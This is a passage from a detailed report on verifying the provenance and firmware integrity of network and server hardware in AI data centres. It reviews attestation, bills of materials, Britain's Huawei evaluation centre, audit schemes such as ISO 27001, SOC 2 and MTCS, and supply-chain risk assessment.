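Attestation records what ran at start-up, so it may also miss an intruder who later exploits a flaw in memory. The vendor usually supplies the expected values, as with NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, so attestation can reveal tampering by a courier or a previous customer but not malicious code in an official release.

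### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components and versions in a product's code, and a hardware bill of materials (HBOM) lists its physical parts. Under a framework CISA published in 2023, an HBOM can also record who made each part and where. The operator checks both documents against databases of known flaws and lists of banned suppliers.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) for AMI's MegaRAC would have shown a server maker that the product contained an old version of lighttpd. Without such a list of components, an operator may not know that a newly announced flaw affects its switches. The list is most useful in the days after an announcement, when staff have to find every affected machine.

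A bill of materials does not show that the components it lists are safe. In March 2024, Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found a backdoor in xz, a widely used open-source compression tool, after noticing that logins took half a second too long. An accurate software bill of materials would have listed the two affected versions of xz as ordinary components, so it would have helped operators find them only after Freund reported the backdoor. Vendors also write these lists themselves, and someone who secretly adds code or a chip will not list it.

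### Watching the traffic

Staff can test a new switch on an isolated network, as they would an update, and record every connection it attempts. After installation, they can keep recording with equipment from another supplier. A switch rarely needs to start connections to the internet, so a connection to an unfamiliar address stands out much more than it would on an office computer. CISA found the Contec monitor's behaviour this way.

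Monitoring network traffic needs no reference from the vendor, and it can reveal code that passed all the other checks. But it cannot detect code that stays dormant, such as firmware set to switch off a laser next year, because that code sends nothing. An attacker can also imitate expected traffic, as the SolarWinds intruders did by disguising their messages as the product's own usage reports. FireEye began to uncover the operation after an employee's account showed a newly registered phone that the employee did not recognise.

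### Reading the source code

The remaining way to look for a backdoor in an official release is to read its code. TIA warns that some AI hardware may rely on opaque firmware, and few customers could persuade NVIDIA or Broadcom to let them read all of the code.

In 2023, the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, started a programme that lets customers share one security review of a vendor's firmware. Under S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement), the vendor gives its source code to an approved security company, which publishes a short signed report listing unfixed flaws and the hash of the firmware it reviewed. A customer can use attestation to check that its devices run that version. However, the review has a limited budget, and the next firmware update needs another review.

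#### Britain's Huawei evaluation centre

The longest public record of such reviews comes from Britain. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in November 2010 to examine Huawei's equipment for British telecoms networks. Huawei owned the centre, but the centre's staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. An oversight board supervised the centre from 2014. By the late 2010s, its chair was the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, and its deputy chair was a Huawei executive. Ernst & Young checked each year that the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters.

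HCSEC had 39 staff at the end of 2019. That year it completed 42 reviews of individual products and four of whole networks, according to the *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2020*. Britain's four operators used five versions of the same Huawei 5G base station, and each version needed its own analysis. Huawei said the versions all came from a global product line, but the NCSC saw no evidence of this and so could not rely on reviews from other countries.

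The centre also had to show that the source code it read was the code running in British networks. Its staff tried to compile the source into a binary, the file that a device runs, and match it with the one Huawei shipped. The two could differ as long as staff could explain every difference. The first attempt, in 2011, failed because Huawei had sent only part of the code. Huawei appears to have supplied the full code for British products only from 2017.

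Even with the full source code, British evaluators struggled to confirm that Huawei's software had been built from it. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* describes build machines that still contained code from earlier builds, and outdated tools that could produce different output from the same source. Some components with the same version number differed significantly. By then the centre had matched source code to the released software for one product, a piece of broadband equipment, but no British operator could install that version because it required other software versions they didn't have.

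By the end of 2019, HCSEC had matched eight builds. The NCSC still doubted that this would last, because Huawei was treating each match as a special project instead of fixing its normal build process. A match shows only that the reviewers read the right code, and the board had stressed that it gives no assurance about the code's quality or security.

The Huawei code reviewed by the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) was poor. HCSEC reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British operators in 2018, and significantly more in 2019. The problems included default passwords, weak encryption and memory errors that outsiders might reach over the network. In 2019, the centre also found critical flaws in broadband equipment. Huawei fixed them, but the fix added a command that could switch off some of the product's other defences.

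The NCSC did not believe that the defects resulted from Chinese state interference. It blamed basic engineering failures that many kinds of attackers could exploit, and in 2020 it knew of no attacks in Britain that had used the flaws found the previous year. These findings are evidence against treating every serious flaw in Chinese equipment as a backdoor, but they can't rule out a backdoor disguised as a careless error, because the two can look the same in the code.

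Inspections became harder after the United States restricted sales to Huawei in May 2019. The company began replacing American components, and HCSEC expected to need more hardware analysts to examine the new designs. The *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* records progress in 2020 on matching builds and repairing known flaws, but no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's code.

In its 2020 report, the board offered only "limited assurance", less than it had given a few years earlier, even though the centre had spent nine years examining a single supplier, which paid for the work. An AI data centre has dozens of suppliers, and their firmware changes often. For example, NVIDIA's published history for its GB300 chips lists six releases, each of which would have made an earlier code review out of date.

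### What AI changed in 2026

AI has made it easier to study firmware without the vendor's help. In October 2026, 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that hobbyists were using AI to reconstruct the source code of commercial games from the finished programs, which used to take volunteer teams years. TechSpot explained in *Decompilation on Steroids* that the task suits AI because a computer can check the result by compiling the reconstructed code and comparing the output with the original program.

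The same method could help with firmware. A reviewer who can reconstruct source code that compiles to exactly the shipped file does not need the vendor's source code. This would have avoided much of HCSEC's matching problem. It would also let a Chinese operator study an American vendor's firmware, or the reverse, on equal terms.

Some vendors encrypt their firmware, licences may forbid reconstructing its source code, and the reviewer needs the right compiler to reproduce the original firmware exactly. Reconstructed code also lacks the programmers' comments, so someone still has to work out why a strange function exists. Attackers can use the same tools, and they need to find only one flaw.

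AI can also help prove that code has certain properties. Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in October 2026 that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Claude had to fix bugs in some of them first. Such proofs used to take a lot of work, and the one for seL4, a small operating-system core, took about 20 person-years.

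A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. One example in Anthropic's announcement, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, shows that certain test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A similar proof could rule out many of the errors that HCSEC found. It would not have caught the master password in Juniper's firewalls, because checking a password against a hidden value doesn't cause a memory error. To exclude that backdoor, someone would have to state and prove that only listed accounts can log in.

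Specialists want more of this work. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts what mattered most for securing AI. Better auditing methods ranked seventh and formal proofs of security properties ninth. Several authors disclose that they work for companies that would benefit.

### The December 2026 cryptography announcement

Signatures, attestation and platform certificates all depend on nobody being able to work out a private key from its public key. Anyone who worked out a switch maker's private key could sign any firmware, and every switch that trusted the key would accept it.

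On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. They did not name the affected algorithms or publish how they found the weaknesses.

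The statement did not mention firmware signatures, and outsiders don't know whether the weaknesses would let someone forge one or how much computing that would take. Three days earlier, the NSA had told operators of national security systems to list their public-key algorithms and move faster to the new standards (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). This suggests that the problem lies in older public-key methods, which most firmware signatures also use. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (December 2026). If so, firmware signed with RSA keys at least that long is probably safe from these findings for now. Many other devices use elliptic-curve signatures, and it is unclear from the report whether those are affected.

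Firmware signatures would be unusually hard to replace because manufacturers often fix a device's public key, or the code that checks signatures, permanently in a chip. A website, by contrast, can change its keys in an afternoon. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that the NSA warned some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. Ishikiriyama (2026), in *The NSA Urges Faster PQC Migration*, lists firmware signing and hardware roots of trust among the agency's top priorities. Ishikiriyama's company, wolfSSL, sells software for both. From 1 January 2027, new equipment for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms.

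The security of the new methods is also somewhat uncertain. Earlier that week, Anthropic had published separate research that weakened the mathematics behind two of the standards, including the signature standard ML-DSA. Otto reported that the company said the method posed no practical threat but that it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature method that no production system used.

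Hash-based signatures avoid both kinds of mathematics, because their security depends only on the hash function. The NSA has recommended two such schemes for firmware since 2022. Their main drawback is that each key can safely sign only a limited number of files, and a vendor that loses count could let an attacker forge a signature. Vendors release few firmware versions, so this limit matters less for firmware than for a busy website.

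Operators can also protect equipment they already own by recording the hashes of its current firmware and keeping the list offline. They can then detect an altered file even if its forged signature passes the switch's own check. The hashes are probably secure, because the post-quantum standards that Anthropic and OpenAI called unaffected include one based on hash functions.

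## What ISO 27001, SOC 2 and MTCS establish

A lab that rents space or computing power in someone else's data centre can rarely open the switches or copy their firmware, so it usually has to rely on documents from auditors the operator has hired. A large operator in Singapore might provide a certificate for the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, a SOC 2 report from an accounting firm, and a certificate from Singapore's Multi-Tier Cloud Security scheme (MTCS). All three deal mainly with how a company manages security. An auditor can complete the audit for any of them without finding out who made a switch or whether its firmware is genuine.

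### ISO/IEC 27001

ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 27001 but don't certify anyone. An operator hires a certification body, ideally one that a national accreditation body has accredited. The auditors read the operator's documents, visit its sites, interview staff and examine samples of records. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a smaller audit every year. Companies had until 31 October 2025 to move from the 2013 edition to the 2022 one, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*, so nobody should still be relying on a certificate for the 2013 edition.

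The auditors examine the operator's information security management system, which is the set of policies, duties and routines it uses to identify and respond to risks. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022) requires the operator to estimate the likelihood and consequences of each risk, give each one an owner, choose how to treat it, audit itself and correct what fails. These requirements are the same for a hospital, a bank and an AI data centre. The operator also sets its own threshold for acceptable risk. An auditor can object if the operator breaks its own rules, but not merely because the auditor disagrees with its choice of switches.

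The operator also chooses the certificate's scope. It has to consider how its work depends on other organisations, but it can limit the scope to one site, service or department.

The Statement of Applicability is often the most useful ISO 27001 document for a customer. The standard's annex has 93 controls, or security measures, on subjects from staff screening to cable protection. In the statement, the operator lists the controls it needs and why, records whether each is in place, and justifies leaving out any control in the annex. A control can therefore appear in the statement before it is working. Operators often keep the statement confidential, so a customer may have to sign an agreement to see it.

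#### The supplier controls

Five of the annex's controls concern suppliers. ISO/IEC 27002, a companion standard, explains how to carry them out. India has adopted it word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2022).

| Control | What the operator must do | An example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 5.19 | Manage the risks of using suppliers' products and services | Define which systems each supplier can access, monitor or control |
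| 5.20 | Agree security requirements with each supplier | Obtain a right to audit and a list of the supplier's authorised staff |
| 5.21 | Manage risks in the supply chain for computing and communications products | Trace the origin of critical components |
| 5.22 | Monitor changes in suppliers' security and services | Watch for new subcontractors or a move to another location |
| 5.23 | Set rules for buying, using and leaving cloud services | Settle which security tasks belong to the provider and which to the customer |

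Control 5.21 comes closest to addressing provenance. Its 13 points of guidance include tracing components, getting assurance that products have no unexpected features, and using tamper labels, hashes or digital signatures to check that parts are genuine and unaltered. An operator that did all this well would know a good deal about its switches.

But auditors certify an operator against ISO 27001, where control 5.21 is a single sentence calling for processes to manage supply-chain risk. The 13 points are advice. One operator might trace every switch to its factory while another keeps a list of approved vendors and sends them a yearly questionnaire, and both could pass. Another standard, ISO/IEC 27036-3, covers hardware and software that reach a buyer through many layers of suppliers, but iTeh Standards' *Cybersecurity* also describes it as guidance.

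The Bureau of Indian Standards text also acknowledges that buyers generally can't inspect their vendors' quality control, but suggests they can still make "reliable judgments based on the reputation of the vendor". Reputation may help buyers avoid shoddy products, but it doesn't help much with suspected backdoors. Huawei and NVIDIA each have a good reputation in either Washington or Beijing and a poor one in the other, and Juniper and SolarWinds were well-regarded suppliers when intruders altered their code.

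Under the guidance on control 5.19, an operator that can't impose requirements on a supplier should take this into account when choosing the product and add other controls to compensate. Most operators can't dictate terms to NVIDIA or Broadcom, but they can encrypt traffic at the endpoints and keep the management network off the internet.

#### How a scope statement reads

Certification bodies often publish their certificates. One ordinary example is BSI's *IP ServerOne Solutions Sdn Bhd*, an entry for a hosting company in Cyberjaya, Malaysia. It is used here only because anyone can read it.

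The certificate covers the "provision of data centre operations and related support functions" for hosting services, which include cloud services, colocation (renting out space for customers' own equipment), managed services and consulting. It refers to version 14 of the Statement of Applicability, dated 16 March 2026. Its dates, 4 July 2016 to 3 July 2028, span several three-year cycles and begin before the 2022 edition of the standard to which it now refers.

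This shows that the certificate covers data-centre operations, not only the head office. The entry gives one address, so a customer of any other site would need to ask whether the certificate includes it. The customer would also need the Statement of Applicability to find out which controls apply. A second certificate in the same entry, for cloud security, refers to version 13 of the statement, so a customer should ask for the version that matches the certificate it relies on.

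Scope statements do not normally name equipment makers or vendors with remote access. Their absence from this one reveals nothing about the company.

### SOC 2

SOC 2 is an audit report, not a certificate. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria, and an independent accounting firm examines the operator and gives an opinion. The report also contains the operator's description of its system, a list of its controls and, in the fuller version, the auditor's tests and their results. It can exceed a hundred pages, and companies normally share it only in confidence.

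A SOC 2 Type 2 report covers a period, usually three to twelve months, and the auditor tests whether the controls worked during that time. A Type 1 report covers a single date and assesses only whether the controls were suitably designed and in place. For example, an operator with a sound policy for removing former employees' accounts could get a good Type 1 report even if it had never removed an account.

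The operator decides which system a SOC 2 report describes. Every report covers security, and the operator can add availability, confidentiality, processing integrity and privacy. The criteria are the same for everyone, but each operator designs its own controls to meet them. The written description therefore matters more than the existence of a report. If the description leaves out the building-management system, the auditor has no reason to test who can log in to the chillers.

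#### Exceptions

Auditors can't check every event, so they test samples. When a control failed in a sample, the auditor records an exception in the report, such as two former employees whose accounts stayed open for a month. The auditor may still give a favourable opinion if the failure was minor or other controls made up for it. If the failures mean the operator did not meet one of the criteria, the auditor should qualify the opinion. A lab that reads only the opinion will miss the smaller failures, which may be the ones it cares about.

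A report without exceptions can also miss problems. Suppose 500 people left an operator and its contractors during the year, and ten of them still had working logins by mistake. An intruder would need only one of those logins. An auditor who checked 25 departures at random would have about a 60% chance of finding none of the ten.

#### Vendors and subcontractors

SOC 2 criterion CC9.2 requires the operator to assess and manage risks from its vendors and business partners. For a switch maker, an auditor might confirm that the operator sent a security questionnaire and that a manager reviewed the answers. The auditor would not normally visit the switch maker or test whether its answers were true.

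When a subcontractor performs part of the service, the operator can have the SOC 2 auditor test the subcontractor's controls too (the inclusive method) or carve the subcontractor out. A carve-out report describes what the subcontractor does and which controls the operator expects it to have, but the auditor tests only how the operator supervises it. Carving out is more common because the inclusive method needs the subcontractor's cooperation.

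If a cloud company runs its AI servers in another company's building, its SOC 2 report can carve out the building's owner, and with it the guards, power supply and cooling plant. A lab that wants to know who maintains the cooling controllers then needs the owner's SOC 2 report, which may in turn carve out the maintenance contractor.

A switch maker usually isn't carved out, because it sells a product and does not run part of the service. It is a vendor under CC9.2, so the report doesn't mention its factories and build servers, even as a gap. In 2020 the AICPA introduced SOC for Supply Chain, a separate report in which an auditor examines a manufacturer's or distributor's own controls. This report would be much more relevant to a switch, but it is far less common than SOC 2.

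### MTCS

Singapore published its cloud standard, SS 584, in November 2013. Accredited certification bodies audit cloud providers against it, and a certificate lasts three years with an audit every year, according to *Compliance and certification* by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's telecoms and media regulator. As with ISO 27001, the provider chooses which services to certify. In the main stage of the audit, auditors check whether the controls exist and how they work in practice, according to the American audit firm Schellman.

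IMDA's *Multi-Tier Cloud Security Singapore Standard* (2016) matches the scheme's three levels to the harm a breach could do. Level 1 suits systems such as websites with public information. Level 2 is for most organisations' important data, such as email and customer records. Level 3 adds stricter controls for regulated organisations that hold highly confidential business data, financial records or medical records. A lab would presumably want Level 3 for its model weights, but the levels rank data by sensitivity and don't account for the attacker's skill, so a hospital may need Level 3 even if no foreign intelligence agency ever targets it.

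MTCS builds on ISO 27001 and has 535 controls, according to Microsoft. BSI counts 19 areas of requirements, including one on third parties. The two schemes overlap, so an operator can reuse much of its ISO evidence for MTCS, and the same firm may carry out both audits. A customer should not treat the two certificates as independent confirmation of each other. If the operator's equipment inventory omits a modem, both audits may start from the same incomplete list.

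MTCS is voluntary, but providers need it for the Singapore government's bulk tenders for public cloud services. IMDA's register lists Level 3 infrastructure services from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent alongside those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The scheme applies the same controls to all of them and does not cover what their governments might demand, so Level 3 certification can't settle American and Chinese suspicions of each other's providers.

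#### The provider's disclosures

Unlike ISO 27001 and SOC 2, MTCS has a standard form in which each provider describes its service so that customers can compare providers. Fujitsu's *Cloud Service Provider Disclosure (SS 584:2020 MTCS)* (2023), for example, has 26 items. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, completed the same form in *Cloud service provider self-disclosure (MTCS SS584:2020)* (2024).

Several items help a cautious customer. The provider states where it keeps data, whether data can leave those countries, and whether customers may audit the network and the data centre. It must also identify "areas of critical dependency" on third parties. No item covers who made the hardware, who wrote its firmware or which vendors can log in. A provider could list a switch maker as a critical dependency, but the form has only two blank lines for all such dependencies.

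The Art of Service's *ISO 27002:2022 5.21*, a commercial comparison of security frameworks, illustrates how little of this material concerns hardware. It matches ISO's supply-chain control with four criteria in SOC 2 but only the dependency item in MTCS. FedRAMP High, the strictest tier of the US government's cloud programme, has 16 matching controls, including ones for inspecting components and checking that they are authentic. These counts are a crude measure, because one control can matter more than ten others, but they suggest that customers concerned about components should also ask whether an operator has FedRAMP authorisation.

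#### What changed in 2026

Enterprise Singapore (2026), the government agency that oversees national standards, invited comments until 9 July on a revised SS 584, which adds a category called "cloud service resilience". The Singapore Standards eShop now sells the finished SS 584:2026, but IMDA's certification page still describes the 2020 edition. Customers should therefore check which edition a certificate refers to.

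Singapore has also decided that voluntary schemes are not enough for its largest data centres. On 7 October 2026 Parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill, which will require major operators to hold a licence. An operator qualifies if it averages at least S$100 million in annual revenue from users in Singapore, or if its operations need at least 10 megawatts of electrical capacity. *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres meet one of these thresholds. Changes to the Cybersecurity Act will also require most of these data centres to report cyber incidents.

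Zaidi (2026), in *Singapore passes Bill to tighten security, sustainability rules for major data centres*, describes the Bill's aim as preventing disruptions like a 2023 outage that affected banking and payments. The risks Lee lists include fires, floods, power cuts and configuration mistakes. A licence should therefore make a long outage less likely, whatever its cause, but like MTCS, it does not certify where equipment was made.

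### Three questions for an operator

Suppose that in December 2026 a lab plans to rent servers in a Singapore data centre. The operator sends an ISO 27001 certificate for the site, a SOC 2 Type 2 report for the year to 30 September 2026, and an MTCS Level 3 certificate with its disclosure form. The lab asks who made the switches, whether their firmware has been altered, and who can log in to them remotely.

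| Question | ISO 27001 | SOC 2 Type 2 | MTCS Level 3 | Further evidence to request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the switches? | No answer | Perhaps a brand name in the system description | Perhaps a brand name among the dependencies | Inventory with models and serial numbers; hardware bill of materials; the vendor's list of factories and firmware teams |
| Is their firmware unaltered? | No answer | Evidence that staff approved a sample of updates | Evidence of a process for managing changes | Hashes and attestation results for these switches, and the source of the expected values |
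| Who can log in remotely? | Evidence of a process for granting access | Tests of a sample of accounts, within the described system | Evidence of access controls | Current list of vendor accounts; session recordings; firewall rules; results of a physical search for modems |

The operator can probably answer the first question quickly, because ISO 27001 includes a control on equipment inventories. But an inventory may list only the brand, so the lab has to ask the operator to find out from the vendor which factories made the equipment and who developed the firmware. Refusals are common and don't prove anything, but the lab should record them as unknowns rather than passes.

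The audit documents provide the weakest evidence about firmware. A SOC 2 auditor might examine 25 firmware updates and find that a manager approved them all. The malicious SolarWinds update of 2020 could have passed that test, because a customer's staff would have approved what looked like an ordinary release. Technical attestation can show which firmware the switches booted, but the expected values used for comparison usually come from the vendor.

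The documents are most useful for assessing remote access. If the SOC 2 report covers the management network, the auditor will have tested how the operator creates, reviews and removes accounts, probably including those of outside engineers. The lab should check that the description covers the BMCs, the vendors' cloud-run management software, and the power and cooling controls, although no description will include a modem that nobody knows about. The lab should also look for exceptions and for any building owner carved out of the report.

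The SOC 2 audit period ended more than two months before the lab asked. Operators often cover such a gap with a bridge letter, in which management states that nothing important has changed, but the auditor does not test that statement. The lab may therefore have received no document that covers an engineer's account created in October.

Operators may refuse to share some of this evidence because it would help an attacker. STT Connect, a Singapore cloud provider, says in its MTCS disclosure that it offers its auditors' reports only under a non-disclosure agreement. A lab can sign one or ask to inspect the more sensitive records on the operator's premises, and it has the most influence before it signs the lease.

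### The gap analysis for AI data centres

Even a perfect audit would leave some questions open, because these standards were not written with AI clusters in mind. In its February 2026 report on security standards, the Foundation for American Innovation examined one case, a single-owner, single-tenant data centre used to train frontier models, and looked for places where existing standards assume a different kind of facility. It tried not to tie the analysis to any particular hardware maker.

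The standards it surveyed include ISO 27001, SOC 2, several publications from NIST (among them its large catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53) and the control lists of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It found six main gaps:

| Area | What existing standards assume or omit |
|---|---|
| Traffic | They assume that operators can inspect data at the boundary, but most of an AI cluster's traffic stays inside |
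| Management | They don't reflect how one compromised management system can affect a whole cluster |
| Hardware and firmware | They assume that buyers have more influence over suppliers than AI companies do |
| Checkpoints | They give too little attention to protecting saved copies of a model |
| Detection and response | They rely on monitoring that may not keep up with AI networks, and on shutdowns that waste costly computing time |
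| Physical leaks | They rarely call for protection against stray signals outside classified sites |

The finding about traffic matters most for anyone relying on a certificate, because an auditor can correctly confirm that an operator has firewalls and monitors its network even if nobody inspects the back-end fabric. The foundation says suitable inspection points "simply don't exist" there.

ISO's guidance already recommends tracing hardware components and checking that they are unaltered, but buyers are not obliged to follow it and lack the bargaining power to make suppliers cooperate. A new standard could fairly easily make the guidance mandatory. It would do less to increase buyers' bargaining power unless large buyers or governments insisted on the standard together.

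The analysis compares written standards with a type of facility, so it can't show how often certified data centres have these weaknesses in practice. A well-run operator may go far beyond the standard. The analysis also covers a single-tenant facility, which is simpler than the lab's shared site in Singapore, and the foundation acknowledges that adding more owners, uses and types of hardware makes the problem much harder.

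It suggests building on the existing standards by starting with NIST's controls for high-impact systems and writing an overlay, a supplement that explains how each control applies to an AI cluster. In the meantime, operators should treat the management network as their most sensitive one, vet firmware suppliers, and protect checkpoint storage. They should also agree on names and response plans for events such as theft of weights or sabotage of a training run, since an auditor can hardly test a plan for something the operator has not defined.

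IAPS wants NIST to write a dedicated standard with the US defence and homeland security departments. Guo and Tomlinson published NIST's own draft analysis of the gaps in July 2026. RAND, which has studied earlier American compliance regimes, warns that overly strict rules could slow innovation and keep small firms out.

### Schemes for products and supply chains

Some existing schemes deal with tampering. A lab could ask whether the switch maker, rather than the data-centre operator, has taken part in one.

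| Scheme | What gets the certificate | What the assessor looks at |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 20243 | A technology company, for a chosen range of products | Practices for preventing malicious changes and counterfeit parts |
| SCS 9001 | A company in the communications or computing supply chain | Processes for tracing parts, checking integrity and handling updates |
| Common Criteria | One version of a product in a set configuration | Whether the product meets the security claims made for it |

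#### ISO/IEC 20243

The Open Group, an industry consortium, first published ISO/IEC 20243 in 2013 as the Open Trusted Technology Provider Standard. It covers a product's life from design and sourcing to delivery, maintenance and disposal. A company being assessed must show, for example, how it screens component suppliers, controls changes to source code and protects goods in transit. Assessors examine evidence from a selection of products within the chosen scope.

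The standard covers most of the points at which someone could alter a switch, so it addresses the lab's concern much more directly than ISO 27001 does. But assessors check practices, not the delivered switch, so the certificate would remain valid even if an intelligence agency later intercepted the switch. The Open Group also accepts self-assessments, so a buyer needs to find out whether an outside assessor was involved.

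#### SCS 9001

The Telecommunications Industry Association, an American body, owns SCS 9001, which it says extends ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, to supply-chain security. Companies have to trace components, assess their suppliers, develop software securely and plan for incidents. The standard also applies to makers of power, cooling and surveillance equipment, which data-centre buyers easily forget.

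TIA states that its SCS 9001 scheme certifies processes, not individual products, and doesn't replace the controls that protect systems in use. TIA, which owns the standard and has an interest in promoting it, reports that a Paraguayan tender for modular data centres required SCS 9001 registration for critical components. This one tender shows that a buyer can write the standard into a contract, but not that registered suppliers deliver safer equipment.

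#### Common Criteria

Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is the only one of these schemes that evaluates a product. The vendor, or a group of governments and vendors, writes down what the product should protect and against which threats. A licensed laboratory then examines the design documents and tests the product, and a national authority issues the certificate. The scheme has seven levels of assurance, and from the second level up the laboratory also checks the vendor's procedures for secure delivery.

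The certificate covers only the claims the laboratory evaluated. If those claims concern how a switch authenticates administrators, the laboratory has no general duty to search the firmware for backdoors. The certificate also applies to a particular version, and a data centre that stayed on that version to keep the certificate valid might leave known flaws unpatched. Vendors can apply to extend a certificate to an updated version, but this takes time, and AI hardware often gets new firmware.

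In 2020 Spain's national authority certified a Huawei 5G base station at the fourth level, with some additions. The British oversight board offered limited assurance the same year. The two findings are consistent because the Spanish evaluation covered stated security functions of one product version, while the British reviewers were judging Huawei's engineering more broadly.

Politics also limits where a certificate is recognised. The United States and about 30 other countries have agreed to recognise one another's Common Criteria certificates, mostly at the lower levels. China is not among them and runs its own evaluations. An American certificate for a Broadcom-based switch would therefore have little official standing in China, and the same applies to a Chinese evaluation of a Huawei switch in the United States.

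### The case for general certificates

Despite these limits, ISO 27001, SOC 2 and MTCS are still worth a lab's attention, because most of the known intrusions into network equipment, including those by Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, relied on old flaws and stolen credentials rather than a tampered product.

General audits test the controls that make such intrusions harder. ISO 27001's annex includes controls on privileged accounts, secure logins, technical vulnerabilities, network separation and logging. A SOC 2 Type 2 auditor can check whether staff installed urgent patches on time, such as AMI's fix for the MegaRAC flaw, and whether they closed an engineer's account when the job ended. An operator that can't show that it does these things gains little from knowing which factory made its switches.

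The supplier controls can also strengthen an operator's position in a dispute with a vendor. The Bureau of Indian Standards text recommends contract terms that require a supplier to announce changes in advance and allow the customer to reject them. These terms could let an operator refuse a new remote-diagnostics tool or learn that a firmware team had moved to another country, changes it might otherwise discover from an unfamiliar connection in its firewall logs.

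Certification does not guarantee that controls will work when they are needed. Okta held an ISO 27001 certificate and SOC 2 reports when intruders got into its support system in 2023. One breach doesn't show that certification is useless, but its benefit is hard to measure because careful companies are more likely to seek it and might have had fewer breaches even without it.

The Foundation for American Innovation also describes many of the existing controls as foundational. A lab choosing between two operators has good reason to prefer the one with a recent Type 2 report that covers the management network and has few exceptions. If both have such a report, the lab can sensibly decide by comparing their answers about switches and firmware.

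## How a supply-chain risk assessment is done

A supply-chain risk assessment is an orderly way to decide whether to keep a switch, once the operator has collected certificates, test results and vendors' answers about it. The operator works out what could go wrong, how likely it is, how much damage it would do and what it would cost to prevent.

*Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual American method. NIST publishes the guide as SP 800-161 and last updated it in November 2024. It is meant for federal agencies, but private companies can use it too. The steps are the same whether an American company is assessing Chinese switches or a Chinese company is assessing American ones.

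### Inventory and criticality

The operator starts by listing its equipment and suppliers. The supplier inventory in SP 800-161 covers direct suppliers and records what each one provides, which systems use it and how important those systems are. For a switch, the inventory might name only the brand and not the company that designed the forwarding chip. Boyens and colleagues therefore also advise looking further up the chain for companies that several suppliers share. Many server brands, for example, use AMI's firmware.

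The controls the guide marks as a baseline include inspecting equipment and checking that it is genuine, but not keeping provenance records, reviewing suppliers or maintaining the supplier inventory. An organisation could therefore meet the baseline without gathering the information this kind of assessment starts from.

The operator then ranks components by criticality, or how badly its work would suffer if they failed or someone tampered with them. Working from the top down, it might start with a task such as training a model and trace what the task depends on, from the AI servers to the back-end fabric and finally the switches. Working from the bottom up, it picks a part, such as a valve controller in the cooling system, and asks what would stop if it failed. The bottom-up pass is good at finding cheap parts that nobody thought important. The guide also treats shared protective functions,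 such as logins and encryption, as critical.

### Ownership, attack paths and existing controls

For each critical component, the operator finds out who owns the supplier and which governments have power over it. American officials call this foreign ownership, control or influence. A vendor with headquarters in one country and its firmware team in another may be subject to the power of both governments. The operator should record what each government could legally demand, whether the company could refuse, and whether an export ban could cut off spare parts.

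It then writes out possible attack paths as short stories, which the guide calls threat scenarios. For a switch from a distrusted vendor, they might include these:

- The vendor's government makes it sign an altered update, which copies administrators' passwords and sends them out through the support connection.
- Criminals exploit a known flaw that the operator has not patched.
- A trade dispute stops deliveries, and the operator runs out of spares.

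Only the path through the altered update depends on the vendor's cooperation. The known flaw could just as easily be in a trusted vendor's switch, and the trade dispute requires no attacker. Boyens and colleagues include accidents, equipment failures and political disruption alongside deliberate attacks. Their example of a foreign government influencing suppliers involves a 20% tax on circuit boards rather than spying.

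An assessment should also compare sabotage through a component with cruder methods, because a state willing to attack a data centre with drones does not need a hidden function in a switch to damage it. According to WilmerHale, drone strikes hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026.

Next, the operator checks which existing controls would block each path. A firewall rule that allows only listed addresses might stop the stolen passwords from leaving, but not if the support connection's address is on the list. Encryption between the AI servers would protect the weights from the switch but would not prevent a shortage of spare parts. A certificate is evidence that the operator has a process, so someone still has to test whether the control works on each path.

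### Likelihood, impact and treatment

SP 800-161 combines likelihood and impact in one formula:

risk exposure = impact × likelihood

In one of its examples, a software company faces a 20% yearly chance of losing $350 million because it failed to patch a reused component. The exposure is $70 million, above the $20 million the company's risk committee will accept from a single incident.

The formula gives a 20% chance of losing $350 million the same exposure as a certain loss of $70 million, although a $350 million loss is much more likely to bankrupt the company. Boyens and colleagues suggest recording a worst-case or "100-year" impact beside the most likely one, which partly solves this problem.

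Their examples also show that assessors can label likelihoods inconsistently. In the tax example, the same 10% yearly probability counts as "moderate" before the company acts and "low" afterwards.

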